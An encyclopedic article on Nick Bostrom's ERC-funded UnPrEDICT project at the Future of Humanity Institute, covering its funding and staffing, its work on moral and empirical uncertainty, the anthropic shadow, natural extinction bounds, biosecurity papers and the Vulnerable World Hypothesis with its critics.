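# UnPrEDICT: Nick Bostrom's European Research Council Project on Precaution and Catastrophic Threats

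## The grant, its purpose and its place at the Future of Humanity Institute

UnPrEDICT was a research project on how governments and other decision-makers should handle threats that are speculative but could be catastrophic, such as engineered pathogens or very advanced artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom led it at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research group that he founded in 2005 and directed until it closed in April 2024. The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funding body for basic research, funded it with an Advanced Grant of about €2 million. The project aimed to supplement or replace the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against serious possible harm.

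Advanced Grants fund established researchers to carry out projects of their own design. Most applicants fail. In the 2026 round, the ERC funded 9.6% of 3,329 proposals, according to the University of Oxford's *Fourteen Oxford academics awarded major European Research Council Advanced Grants* (2026). Bostrom applied under the 2014 call, and the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015) announced the award on 25 August 2015. Grant agreement 669751 provided €2,066,976 for work from 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2020. *UnPrEDICT*, a data sheet that reproduces the EU's open data, gives the sum and the dates. The last reporting period ended on 31 March 2021, six months after the planned finish. Some descriptions put the award in 2016 or 2017, when the work became visible. Applications for the project's research fellowship closed in January 2016,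 and its first journal papers came out in 2017.

Oxford's announcement expands UnPrEDICT as "Uncertainty and Precaution: Ethical Decisions Involving Catastrophic Threats", but CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of the research it funds, has "Environmental" instead of "Ethical". Oxford's version fits the plan better, since only one of the three planned case studies was about the environment.

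### The precautionary principle and the two objections

The best-known statement of the weak form of the precautionary principle, the Rio Declaration of 1992, holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing cost-effective measures. This does not require anyone to take a particular action. The strong form shifts the burden of proof, so an activity that might do grave harm must wait until its proponents have shown that it is safe. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* found that uses in EU law range from light measures, such as codes of practice, to strong ones in which authorities act on less evidence and ban products.

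Critics often object that the weak form of the precautionary principle is close to a truism, while the strong form forbids everything, including inaction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this argument in *Laws of Fear* (2005). Bostrom's project started from two more specific objections.

If precaution is to last until the science is settled, someone has to do the research, and in some fields the research could itself cause a catastrophe. In gain-of-function work, virologists alter a pathogen, for instance so that it spreads more easily between mammals, to learn whether nature could produce the same change. If the altered strain escaped, it could start the kind of pandemic the work was meant to help forecast. Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate on a large scale, poses a similar problem. Chemists can learn about reflective particles by releasing a small amount into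 the stratosphere, but they would learn very little about the effect on monsoon rains. A trial big and long enough to separate its effect on rainfall from natural variation would be close to geoengineering itself.

This problem does not affect the weak form of the principle, which never requires research, but the weak form also gives no help in deciding whether to run the experiment. The strong form, applied to the experiment alone, rules it out. It runs into serious difficulty only when ignorance is dangerous too. If a natural influenza strain is a few mutations away from causing a pandemic, and a ban on the study would leave that undiscovered, the strong form rules out both the study and the ban. Such cases are rarer than the project's statement of its aims suggests, because most work on speculative threats consists of modelling and argument and endangers nobody directly. But gain-of-function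 research is plausibly one of them.

The best reply for this kind of case is Daniel Steel's, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). For Steel, a usable version of the principle specifies how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what the response is. It must also be consistent, which means it may not recommend a precaution that the same version would rule out. Among the precautions that pass this test, one takes the less costly. In the influenza case, laboratory escapes have happened and their mechanism is well understood, while the claim that this study would avert a pandemic may be conjecture. An evidence standard that admits the danger of an escape but excludes the claim about averting a pandemic gives a definite verdict against the study. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it helps much less when the evidence on both sides is equally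 thin, as UnPrEDICT's word "speculative" implies. Somebody then has to weigh probabilities against stakes, as the Future of Humanity Institute's own proposal for gain-of-function research did. The institute's *Annual Review 2016* describes a working paper by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Sebastian Farquhar and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that would handle such research through liability insurance, which puts a price on the risk that a laboratory imposes on everyone else.

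The other objection is that the principle ignores moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which ethical view or ethical weights are right. According to the project, many decisions depend more on ethical parameters than on unresolved scientific questions. CORDIS lists obligations to future generations, the intrinsic value of nature, and discount rates (the yearly percentage by which an analyst marks down future costs and benefits) as examples.

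Arithmetic supports this for distant harms. Damage of €1 trillion two hundred years from now counts as about €137 billion today at a discount rate of 1%, and as about €2.7 billion at 3%. The choice of rate, which depends on ethics and economics, changes the answer fiftyfold, so scientists would have to disagree fiftyfold about the probability of the damage for their disagreement to matter as much. On speculative threats they may well disagree by that much or more, and the factual dispute can then matter more than the ethical one. For a catastrophe ten years away, the choice between 1% and 3% makes little difference, although the weight given to people who would never be born still matters. The objection therefore holds as a claim about "many decisions", but it is weaker for the risks that Bostrom most wanted to study.

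Stephen Gardiner's "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) offers defenders a partial answer. Gardiner limits the principle to cases where it makes sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule known as maximin. He takes three conditions for this from John Rawls: decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, they care little for gains beyond what the cautious option already secures, and the other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic, so that a mere fantasy of disaster cannot halt a policy. The second and third conditions are value judgements, so this version does include ethics, but it has no procedure for people who disagree, or are personally unsure, about whether an outcome is unacceptable or a gain dispensable. Steel argues for impartiality between generations, which takes a side on an ethical question instead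 of hedging across the possible answers. A reduced form of the objection therefore survives, because even the principle's best versions lack a method for handling ethical uncertainty.

Philosophers also had not settled how precaution relates to the standard theory of rational choice. CORDIS lists another EU-funded project on whether the precautionary principle is inconsistent with decision theory, and whether precaution is an aversion to risk or to uncertainty.

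### The plan of work

The project had three work packages. The first was meant to develop methods for handling moral uncertainty by combining existing work on the subject with voting theory, the study of how to turn many rankings into one choice. It was also meant to identify the ethical parameters that make the largest practical difference, an exercise that the discounting example illustrates on a small scale.

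Work package two added empirical uncertainty, or uncertainty about facts. It listed three problems: information hazards (risks that arise from spreading true information), the anthropic shadow (a proposed bias that arises because catastrophes that leave no observers are missing from the historical record), and doubt about whether one's model is sound. The work package was meant to produce a single framework for moral and empirical uncertainty.

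The third package would derive "mid-level principles" from that framework, more specific than an instruction to maximise expected value and more general than a safety rule for one laboratory. Three case studies were to supply the material: geoengineering, dual-use biotechnology (work that can serve medicine or weapons), and automation and machine intelligence. This order was ambitious, because the case studies would have to go ahead without the theory if it came late. In CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers April 2020 to March 2021, information hazards replace geoengineering. The project had therefore lost its one plainly environmental case, although the database still called it "Environmental".

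### Who worked on it

FHI advertised four postdoctoral posts in December 2015. Three were at a new Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and covered technical AI safety, AI policy and AI strategy. The fourth was for UnPrEDICT. According to Conn's *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* (2015), FHI wanted a "strong generalist" to develop decision procedures for empirical uncertainty about existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The fellow would work on information hazards and on situations where the main uncertainty is about the model itself, and might build a framework for evaluating uncertain risks from nuclear weapons, climate change, biotechnology or future AI. A decision-theoretic approach was optional. Nearly all of this work belongs to the second work package; on the moral side, FHI asked only for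 familiarity with the issues. In its review of 2016, FHI listed Piers Millett, Miles Brundage and Jan Leike among the year's research hires but did not connect any of them with the fellowship.

There is no public payroll, so we have to infer who was paid from the grant from job titles, biographies and acknowledgements. Bostrom was the principal investigator. After him, the evidence is strongest for Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by background who worked at FHI for most of its existence. The University of Oxford's *Dr Anders Sandberg* mentions work on "the ERC UnPredict project", and Quartz's *Anders Sandberg* lists him as a senior research fellow on the programme, alongside a post on FHI's collaboration with the insurer Amlin. Such a title normally comes with a salary, and the grant probably covered part of his.

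The evidence leans against UnPrEDICT having funded Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher who works on decision theory and epistemology. Levinstein's *Curriculum Vitæ* lists a James Martin Research Fellowship at FHI for 2015–2016, which suggests funding from the Oxford Martin School. Levinstein was already at FHI in 2015, before applications for the UnPrEDICT post closed, and left in summer 2016. But two papers from that period are on the project's publication list.

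Owen Cotton-Barratt did work on information hazards in biotechnology that the project reported to Brussels, and co-wrote two of the listed papers. This shows that he contributed to the project, but not whether the grant paid his salary. Eric Drexler's funding is also unclear. The last periodic report relies heavily on a long study by Drexler for its account of the machine-intelligence case, but Oxford's repository entry for his *Reframing superintelligence* (2019) lists no funder.

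Authorship is a poor guide to what the grant paid for. CORDIS's *Uncertainty and Precaution* lists 14 publications by 22 different people, far more than the grant could have employed. One of them is Millett, whose appointment was supported by a grant from the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy. Another entry, a 2019 paper on the natural rate of human extinction, at first acknowledged money only from Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn. *Author Correction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) added the ERC grant more than four months after publication. Bostrom's paper on openness in AI development is on the ERC list, but *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016) also credits it to a grant from another funder. FHI seems to have run as a single organisation with several funders, and the ERC list seems to show what it produced near the project's themes.

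### FHI's money, its AI programmes and its closure

From 2005 to 2016, FHI got 60% of its funding from the Oxford Martin School, 20% from Amlin and 20% from private donors, according to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024). Sandberg recalls that in the early years staff took on less relevant research to pay the bills. Funding became easier to get after *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the risks of AI. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended $1.5 million for the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint Oxford-Cambridge venture to develop AI policy for governments and industry. In December 2015 Cambridge won just over $15 million for another AI centre, with an Oxford branch under Bostrom, as Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*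 (2015). UnPrEDICT therefore began in the same months as two programmes devoted wholly to AI, with the same director.

The grant was large for an institute of FHI's size. Spread over five years, €2,066,976 comes to about €413,000 a year, or some £355,000 at the early 2017 exchange rate of about 86 pence to the euro. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* (2017) puts FHI's annual revenue and spending at around £1 million each, so the grant was worth a little over a third of its annual spending. EU grants of the period added a flat 25% to direct costs for the university's overheads, which leaves about €331,000 a year for salaries, travel and meetings. That would cover a few researchers at an institute that had around 24 people, including associates and support staff, at the end of 2016.

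Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1,620,452 in March 2017, mostly for reserves. It also made some criticisms that are relevant to UnPrEDICT, a project built around one principal investigator. It wrote that much of FHI's most influential work seemed to be Bostrom's own, and that junior researchers worked without much attention from a senior figure, which it understood to be Bostrom's deliberate choice.

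The Oxford Martin School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) announced up to £13.3 million from Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, with £6 million up front. At its maximum, this later award was about seven times the whole ERC grant. According to Good Ventures, the largest pieces would pay for a training programme under Cotton-Barratt and for staff in biosecurity and the Governance of AI Program. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had come to FHI in 2017 to set up the AI governance programme, which grew out of the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre and became FHI's largest team. Several of its members are among UnPrEDICT's 22 authors. FHI reached about 40 staff just before the pandemic, and by then the ERC grant was a small part of its funding.

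Part of the 2018 award depended on successful hiring, which made FHI vulnerable to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled its appointments. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg says a large part of the £13.3 million went unspent, and he blames the freezes and the faculty's limited capacity to process appointments. The freeze came in the final year of UnPrEDICT's planned term. It may have hindered the unfinished work, but it cannot explain what the project did or didn't do in its first four years.

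The Governance of AI Program left the university in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and other senior and junior researchers also left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of those who remained, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" and recalls a joke unit of effort, the Oxford, equal to the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. His account is an insider's history, described in its own preamble as neither unbiased nor complete, and the faculty might explain its reasons quite differently.

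## Methods for moral and empirical uncertainty

### Moral uncertainty

UnPrEDICT's plan to treat moral uncertainty with voting theory built on an idea that Bostrom had already published. A problem with simply following the moral theory you find most plausible is that it can lead you to do something you think is probably wrong. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence (degree of belief) in a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie. The other 60% is spread over three views that all forbid the pie. If she follows the view she finds most plausible, she eats the pie despite having 60% credence that this is wrong.

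The most widely defended alternative is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. Each theory assigns every option *a* a number, u(a), for how choiceworthy it is. The decision-maker multiplies each number by their credence p in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

EC(a) = p₁u₁(a) + p₂u₂(a) + … + pₙuₙ(a)

This approach copies the standard treatment of uncertainty about facts. But it only works if the theories' numbers share a scale, and philosophers have no agreed way to compare, say, the wrongness of breaking an absolute prohibition with a loss of welfare. It also allows a theory with very little credence to determine the choice if the theory's stakes are high enough, which philosophers call fanaticism.

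Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, instead used the metaphor of a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and vote, and you do what the parliament decides. They believe that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a majority has a reason to bargain with small parties. In fact, the option with the most votes always wins, so the decision is never left to chance. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism lives selfishly but gives part of their income to research on existential risk.

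The metaphor doesn't say what the delegates would agree on. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, filled this gap with a formula from game theory, the asymmetric Nash bargaining solution. It selects the option that maximizes

(u₁(a) − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂(a) − d₂)^p₂ × …

where d is what each theory would get if the talks failed. Nobody can observe what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so d has to be stipulated. One natural choice is the worst available result for each theory.

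Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and 40% in one that favours animal welfare. The donor can choose among three grants, and d is zero for both theories.

| Grant | Value on the poverty theory | Value on the animal theory | Expected choiceworthiness | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to poverty | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| All to animals | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |
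| Joint programme | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |

A donor who maximizes expected choiceworthiness gives everything to poverty relief. The parliament chooses the joint programme, because either of the other grants would be worth nothing to one side's delegates, making the product zero. A lottery with a 60% chance of funding poverty relief and a 40% chance of funding animal welfare would be worth 6 to the poverty delegates and 4 to the animal delegates, which is less than each side gets from the joint programme.

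If the animal theory's stakes are really ten times as large, its column becomes 0, 100 and 45, and expected choiceworthiness switches to giving everything to animals, with a score of 40 against 6. The parliament's decision stays the same, because each delegate compares options only on their own theory's scale. This matters for a project on speculative catastrophes, because under expected choiceworthiness a small credence in a theory that gives enormous weight to future generations could settle every question.

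The parliament also has problems. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in two theories, and each theory assigns high stakes to one of the choices and low stakes to the other. If she considers the choices separately, the Nash solution is to flip a coin for each. If she considers them together, the solution is to follow each theory on the choice where its stakes are higher. On a scale from −10 to 10, this compromise scores 9 under both theories, while the coin flips average 0. The method doesn't specify how many choices to consider together, and considering as many as possible is impractical. When returns are constant, the Nash solution also ranks splitting a budget 60:40 equally with staking all of it on a 60:40 lottery, although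 people who want to split their donations rarely want to gamble with them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that at least one version of expected choiceworthiness is better. They think fanaticism is the strongest reason to resist that conclusion.

Newberry and Ord are more favourable to the parliament but report a further defect. With three theories of equal weight, it can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. They regard accepting such cycles as close to necessary for avoiding fanaticism.

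Little of this work is clearly part of UnPrEDICT. Bostrom's post came six years before the grant. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt thank colleagues but name no funder. Newberry and Ord credit the ERC grant on the cover of their report. Their report comes closest to the proposal's combination of moral uncertainty and voting theory, but it is not on the project's publication list.

For this part of the project, CORDIS instead lists *Modeling the Social Dynamics of Moral Enhancement* (2017), by Sandberg and João Fabiano, and a paper by Bostrom on AI policy. Sandberg and Fabiano simulated a society of agents who play games with one another and can use a technology to change how much they care about other agents' payoffs. Each agent picks the attitude that will satisfy it most. If agents with very low payoffs drop out of the population, the society tends to settle into a fairly cooperative state. However,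 choices that suit each agent can still leave everyone less satisfied. The paper is about how moral attitudes might change once people can choose them, and it gives no advice to someone who is unsure which attitude is right.

The project also reported to the EU that work on moral uncertainty about digital minds had "yielded promising results" but was not ready to publish. Sandberg records that Bostrom and Carl Shulman published on the moral status of digital minds in 2021 and 2022. Neither text is on the project's list, and it is unclear whether they came from the same work.

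### The anthropic shadow

On empirical uncertainty, the project's last report gave most space to the anthropic shadow. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, had argued that this bias makes estimates based on the historical record too low for catastrophes that kill all observers. The derivation was already in Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*. Take a stretch of the past, say a million years. Let P be the chance of a huge volcanic eruption in that time, and Q the chance that humanity survives one. We exist, so either there was no eruption, which has probability 1 − P, or there was one and our ancestors survived it, which has probability PQ. By Bayes' rule,

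Pr(eruption | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This is lower than P unless survival is certain. If P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1, the result is 0.05/0.55, or 1 in 11. The real chance of an eruption is then 5.5 times the chance that survivors have one in their past. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, so Ćirković and colleagues concluded that the record deserves no confidence for events that would certainly exterminate humanity.

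*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) accepts the algebra but rejects the conclusion. The formula gives what survivors should expect to find in their past if P is known, but a risk analyst knows the past and wants to find P. For that purpose, survival is itself evidence that eruptions are rare.

Suppose the record covers eleven periods and shows one eruption, which humanity survived. Compare two hypotheses, P = 1/2 and P = 1/11, with Q still at 0.1. Among survivors, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as likely if P is 1/2. This effect, the shadow, favours the higher rate. But humanity had only a 0.14% chance of lasting eleven periods if P is 1/2, against 39% if P is 1/11, which favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Together, these favour 1/11 by about 72 to 1. The observed frequency is therefore the best-supported estimate of P, just as it would be for a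 coin. In general, the chance of surviving a given number of eruptions doesn't depend on P, so it drops out of the comparison.

Thomas argues that humanity's survival is evidence of a low rate of catastrophe, even though, as a defender of the shadow might object, we could not have observed the alternative. Suppose a Martian has watched Earth from safety. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so it plainly should count our survival as evidence of a low rate. A human who knows all the same facts differs only in knowing "I am the human", and it is hard to see how that could bear on volcanoes. Thomas grants that the full argument depends on a disputed question, whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after they learn who they are. But other answers to that question don't obviously support the shadow. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay, reaches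 the same conclusion as Thomas under both of the main rival theories of how to reason from one's own existence.

Thomas seems to be right, at least about models of this kind. In the history of FHI from the same year, Sandberg still calls the shadow an important potential bias that distorts estimates of many catastrophic risks unless corrected.

The project meant to apply the idea to nuclear war, and its 2020–21 report listed "Nuclear war near misses and anthropic shadows", by Sandberg and others, as forthcoming. The paper does not seem to have appeared. It isn't among the 14 publications that CORDIS lists, and although Sandberg writes in his history that later research applied the shadow to nuclear war, he cites no paper. Nuclear war was a difficult subject for the method even before Thomas's criticism. It would probably leave survivors who could look back on it, so any selection effect would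 be weaker than for an event that kills everyone.

FHI's work on model uncertainty, another problem on the project's list, also predated the grant. In 2010 Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out that when a calculation yields a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be much larger. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a particle accelerator destroys the planet. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes a risk of one in 10 million, a hundred times the calculated risk.

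### The bound on natural extinction

The strongest numerical result on the project's list is the estimate of natural extinction risk by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. They used one main fact, that *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years. If the annual risk μ from natural causes is constant, the chance of surviving t years is

Pr(survival) = e^(−μt)

At an annual extinction risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000, the chance is one in ten. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore concluded that the true risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. These figures measure only how well each rate fits our survival, so someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still accept one. But the method needs no list of hazards, so it covers natural threats that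 nobody has thought of.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that observers might inevitably find a long, safe past. If a species needs a long time to develop the ability to study its own history, any species that can do so will have survived at least that long, however dangerous its world. They tested several assumptions about how long this takes. In the simplest, a species becomes an observer after a fixed time, and only the years after that count as evidence. If that time were 150,000 years, 50,000 years of evidence would remain, and the probable bound would weaken from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 22,000. If humanity had become an observer only today, its past would provide no evidence about the risk. The researchers judged such a bias unlikely to affect their bounds.

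Thomas thinks the correction is unnecessary. It assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers, and so discards evidence that the risk was low. Including that evidence multiplies the original likelihood by a factor that doesn't depend on μ, so the bounds are the same as the original ones. This argument against the anthropic shadow therefore strengthens the extinction bound.

The bound does not cover nuclear war, engineered pathogens or AI, because our ancestors did not face them. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. By the same one-in-ten standard, surviving that long rules out only annual extinction risks above about 1 in 35, which gives little reassurance. The paper shows that natural risk is low, but the claim that human-made risk is higher needs separate evidence. Sandberg therefore overstates the result when he writes that the paper makes a strong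 case for that claim.

### Levinstein's papers

Benjamin Levinstein's two papers lie further from the project's aims. In *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017), Levinstein connects the accuracy of beliefs with success in action, and argues that the right way to score a person's credences depends on the decisions they expect to face. This is somewhat relevant to rare catastrophes, because confusing a risk of one in a million with one in a thousand may matter enormously to a regulator and not at all to a gambler. But Levinstein did not develop it into a method for such risks. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, written with Nate Soares, is about choices that someone else can predict, as when Death predicts which city you will flee to and waits there. Levinstein and Soares defend functional decision theory, on which agents choose as though they were setting the output of their decision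 procedure everywhere it operates, including in the predictor's model of them. The theory has followers in AI safety, but it offers little help to an official deciding about an influenza experiment.

### Biotechnology

The papers on biotechnology are more practical. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett, Sandberg and others argue that security rules designed to control dangerous materials work poorly for dangerous knowledge, which is easy to copy and impossible to take back. They recommend that scientists assess the hazard before they do the work, compare how much the results would help malicious people and defenders, and publish in the way that most favors defenders.

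Advice on acting under uncertainty has to work when many people hold the same information. Sandberg describes a related result, the "unilateralist's curse", which he published with Bostrom and Thomas Douglas in 2016. If ten laboratories can each release a dangerous finding, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one releases it is about 40%. The remedy is to defer to the group's judgement or, better, to build institutions through which the group decides jointly.

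In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017), Sebastian Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Andrew Snyder-Beattie proposed charging risky research projects for their expected harm. The paper is the published version of the insurance scheme that FHI described in 2016. They argue that experts can put rough numbers on an experiment's danger but not on its scientific benefits, so their scheme requires only an estimate of the danger. Either a public body estimates the expected harm, or the law requires laboratories to buy liability insurance and insurers make the estimate. The price becomes part of the project's budget, and the funder decides whether the science is worth the full cost. Laboratories would have a reason to choose safer methods, and scientists would keep control over which projects to fund.

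The main difficulty is setting the price. If a laboratory accident could do €10 trillion of damage, an annual probability of 1 in 10 million implies a charge of €1 million a year, and a probability of 1 in 100,000 implies €100 million. A large grant might absorb the first charge, but the second would end the research. Experts can easily disagree by a factor of 100 about the probability of an accident that has never happened. No insurer could pay out €10 trillion either, so a real policy would need a cap, and the public would bear any losses above it without compensation. The scheme is most useful for moderate risks with some track record. For speculative risks, it at least requires someone to state and defend a probability.

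In *Who Should We Fear More* (2020), Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson asked whether a biological attack is more likely to come from the many actors with few resources or the few powerful ones, such as states. They modelled an attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete. Powerful actors are more likely to succeed at each step but are much rarer. Sandberg and Nelson found that if an attack occurred, the culprit would probably be powerful, because weaker actors' small disadvantages at each step compound over a long chain.

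For example, suppose that a state programme has a 90% chance of completing each step and an amateur 20%, and that there are 10,000 amateurs for every state programme. With ten steps, the state programme is about 340 times as likely to be the source as all the amateurs together. With three steps, the amateurs are about 110 times as likely to be the source. Sandberg and Nelson found the same reversal in their model as the number of steps falls. They also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors most, so policymakers should be especially careful that no new technology or service lets people bypass it.

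## The vulnerable world hypothesis and the studies of AI

In Sandberg and Nelson's model, a long chain of difficult steps keeps most amateurs from carrying out a biological attack. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if someone discovered a weapon that required no difficult steps. Bostrom acknowledges the ERC grant in the paper, and CORDIS presents the paper as a basis for the project's case studies on information hazards and biosecurity.

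### The argument

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck. It cannot put a ball back after drawing it.

To show what a black ball might be like, Bostrom imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. In reality, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In the imagined case, the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, could hardly have persuaded his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government had banned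 nuclear physics, students would have tried to guess the reason, and scientists abroad would have found the method anyway. Nobody could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

The hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world moves far enough out of its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom deliberately set this threshold below extinction. He wanted a harm bad enough that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept these measures to prevent it.

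The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

- States cannot monitor and intercept people well enough to reliably prevent acts that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have diverse motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

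Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability. In Type-1, "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual will cause it. Bostrom finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have an incentive to cause devastation. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". During the Cold War, missile submarines helped deter attack because they could survive it and retaliate. If both superpowers had been able to track and destroy each other's submarines, each would have had reason to attack first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each do a little damage, as in a "worse global warming" where the same emissions heat the planet by 15 or 20°C.

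Type-0 is an accident that better coordination would not have prevented, because even a united world would have judged the risk worth taking. Bostrom imagines a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider this extraordinarily unlikely, but experts sometimes miscalculate. Before the first nuclear test, scientists at Los Alamos correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. But in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo bomb and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of its two lithium isotopes would not contribute.

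### Why policing and global governance

Bostrom considers four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventive policing and global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention as unrealistic, and thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which he calls differential technological development. Scientists could, for example, improve the monitoring of disease outbreaks and avoid work on cheaper uranium enrichment. But if destruction remains easier than protection, this would only postpone the danger.

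Changing motives could help when the outcome depends on only a few states, but it would do little about easy nukes. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. If the number could lie anywhere across four orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, there is about a 7.5% chance that it falls between half the original supply of attackers and all of it. Halving the supply prevents devastation only in that case.

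This leaves policing and global governance, which solve different problems. A state that can stop every terrorist within its borders may still launch a first strike, so preventing a first strike requires an authority above states. If one person could use a pathogen to kill billions, the world would need both, since any country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk. Bostrom concludes that the two together would stabilize "most" vulnerabilities. They would not reliably prevent a Type-0 accident, because a well-governed world could still approve the fatal experiment.

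Bostrom illustrates extreme policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", an intentionally Orwellian name, with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. Bostrom argues that states might have to build the system before they need it, because there may be only hours or days to respond once a dangerous method is public. They could leave most of its powers unused until the need arises.

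He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a future tyrant would only have to switch on. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make ordinary people conformist. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival society left to show a better way. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system, and limiting what each official can see. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a more dangerous one begun in a crisis. Even if the risk of totalitarianism rose, he thinks it might be worth accepting.

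Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and governance, but he leaves open whether other considerations outweigh it and does not conclude that governments should build the panopticon. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as requiring background checks in some laboratories and having only a few, closely monitored companies make DNA to order.

### Objections and replies

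Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk* (2024), object that an authoritarian state could take over such a system, and ask who gets to decide that this risk is acceptable. Hobson and Corry, in *Existential security* (2023), warn that measures taken in humanity's name could put a "global security elite" in charge and preserve existing hierarchies between countries. Maxwell Tabarrok goes further in his essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* (2022), arguing that a global surveillance state would probably increase existential risk overall, partly because rulers with the power to prevent disasters may not use it for that purpose.

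In comments on Tabarrok's essay, defenders reply that critics treat Bostrom's analysis as a recommendation. This is largely right, but it doesn't answer the objection. The paper deliberately gives much more space to the case for surveillance than to the case against it, and this imbalance matters under the paper's own definitions. Civilization could recover from losing 15% of the population, but a permanent global tyranny might count as an existential catastrophe because it could destroy most of humanity's potential. So on Bostrom's own values, surveillance could be worse than the harm it is meant to prevent. Deciding whether to build it would require estimates of both risks, which the paper doesn't provide.

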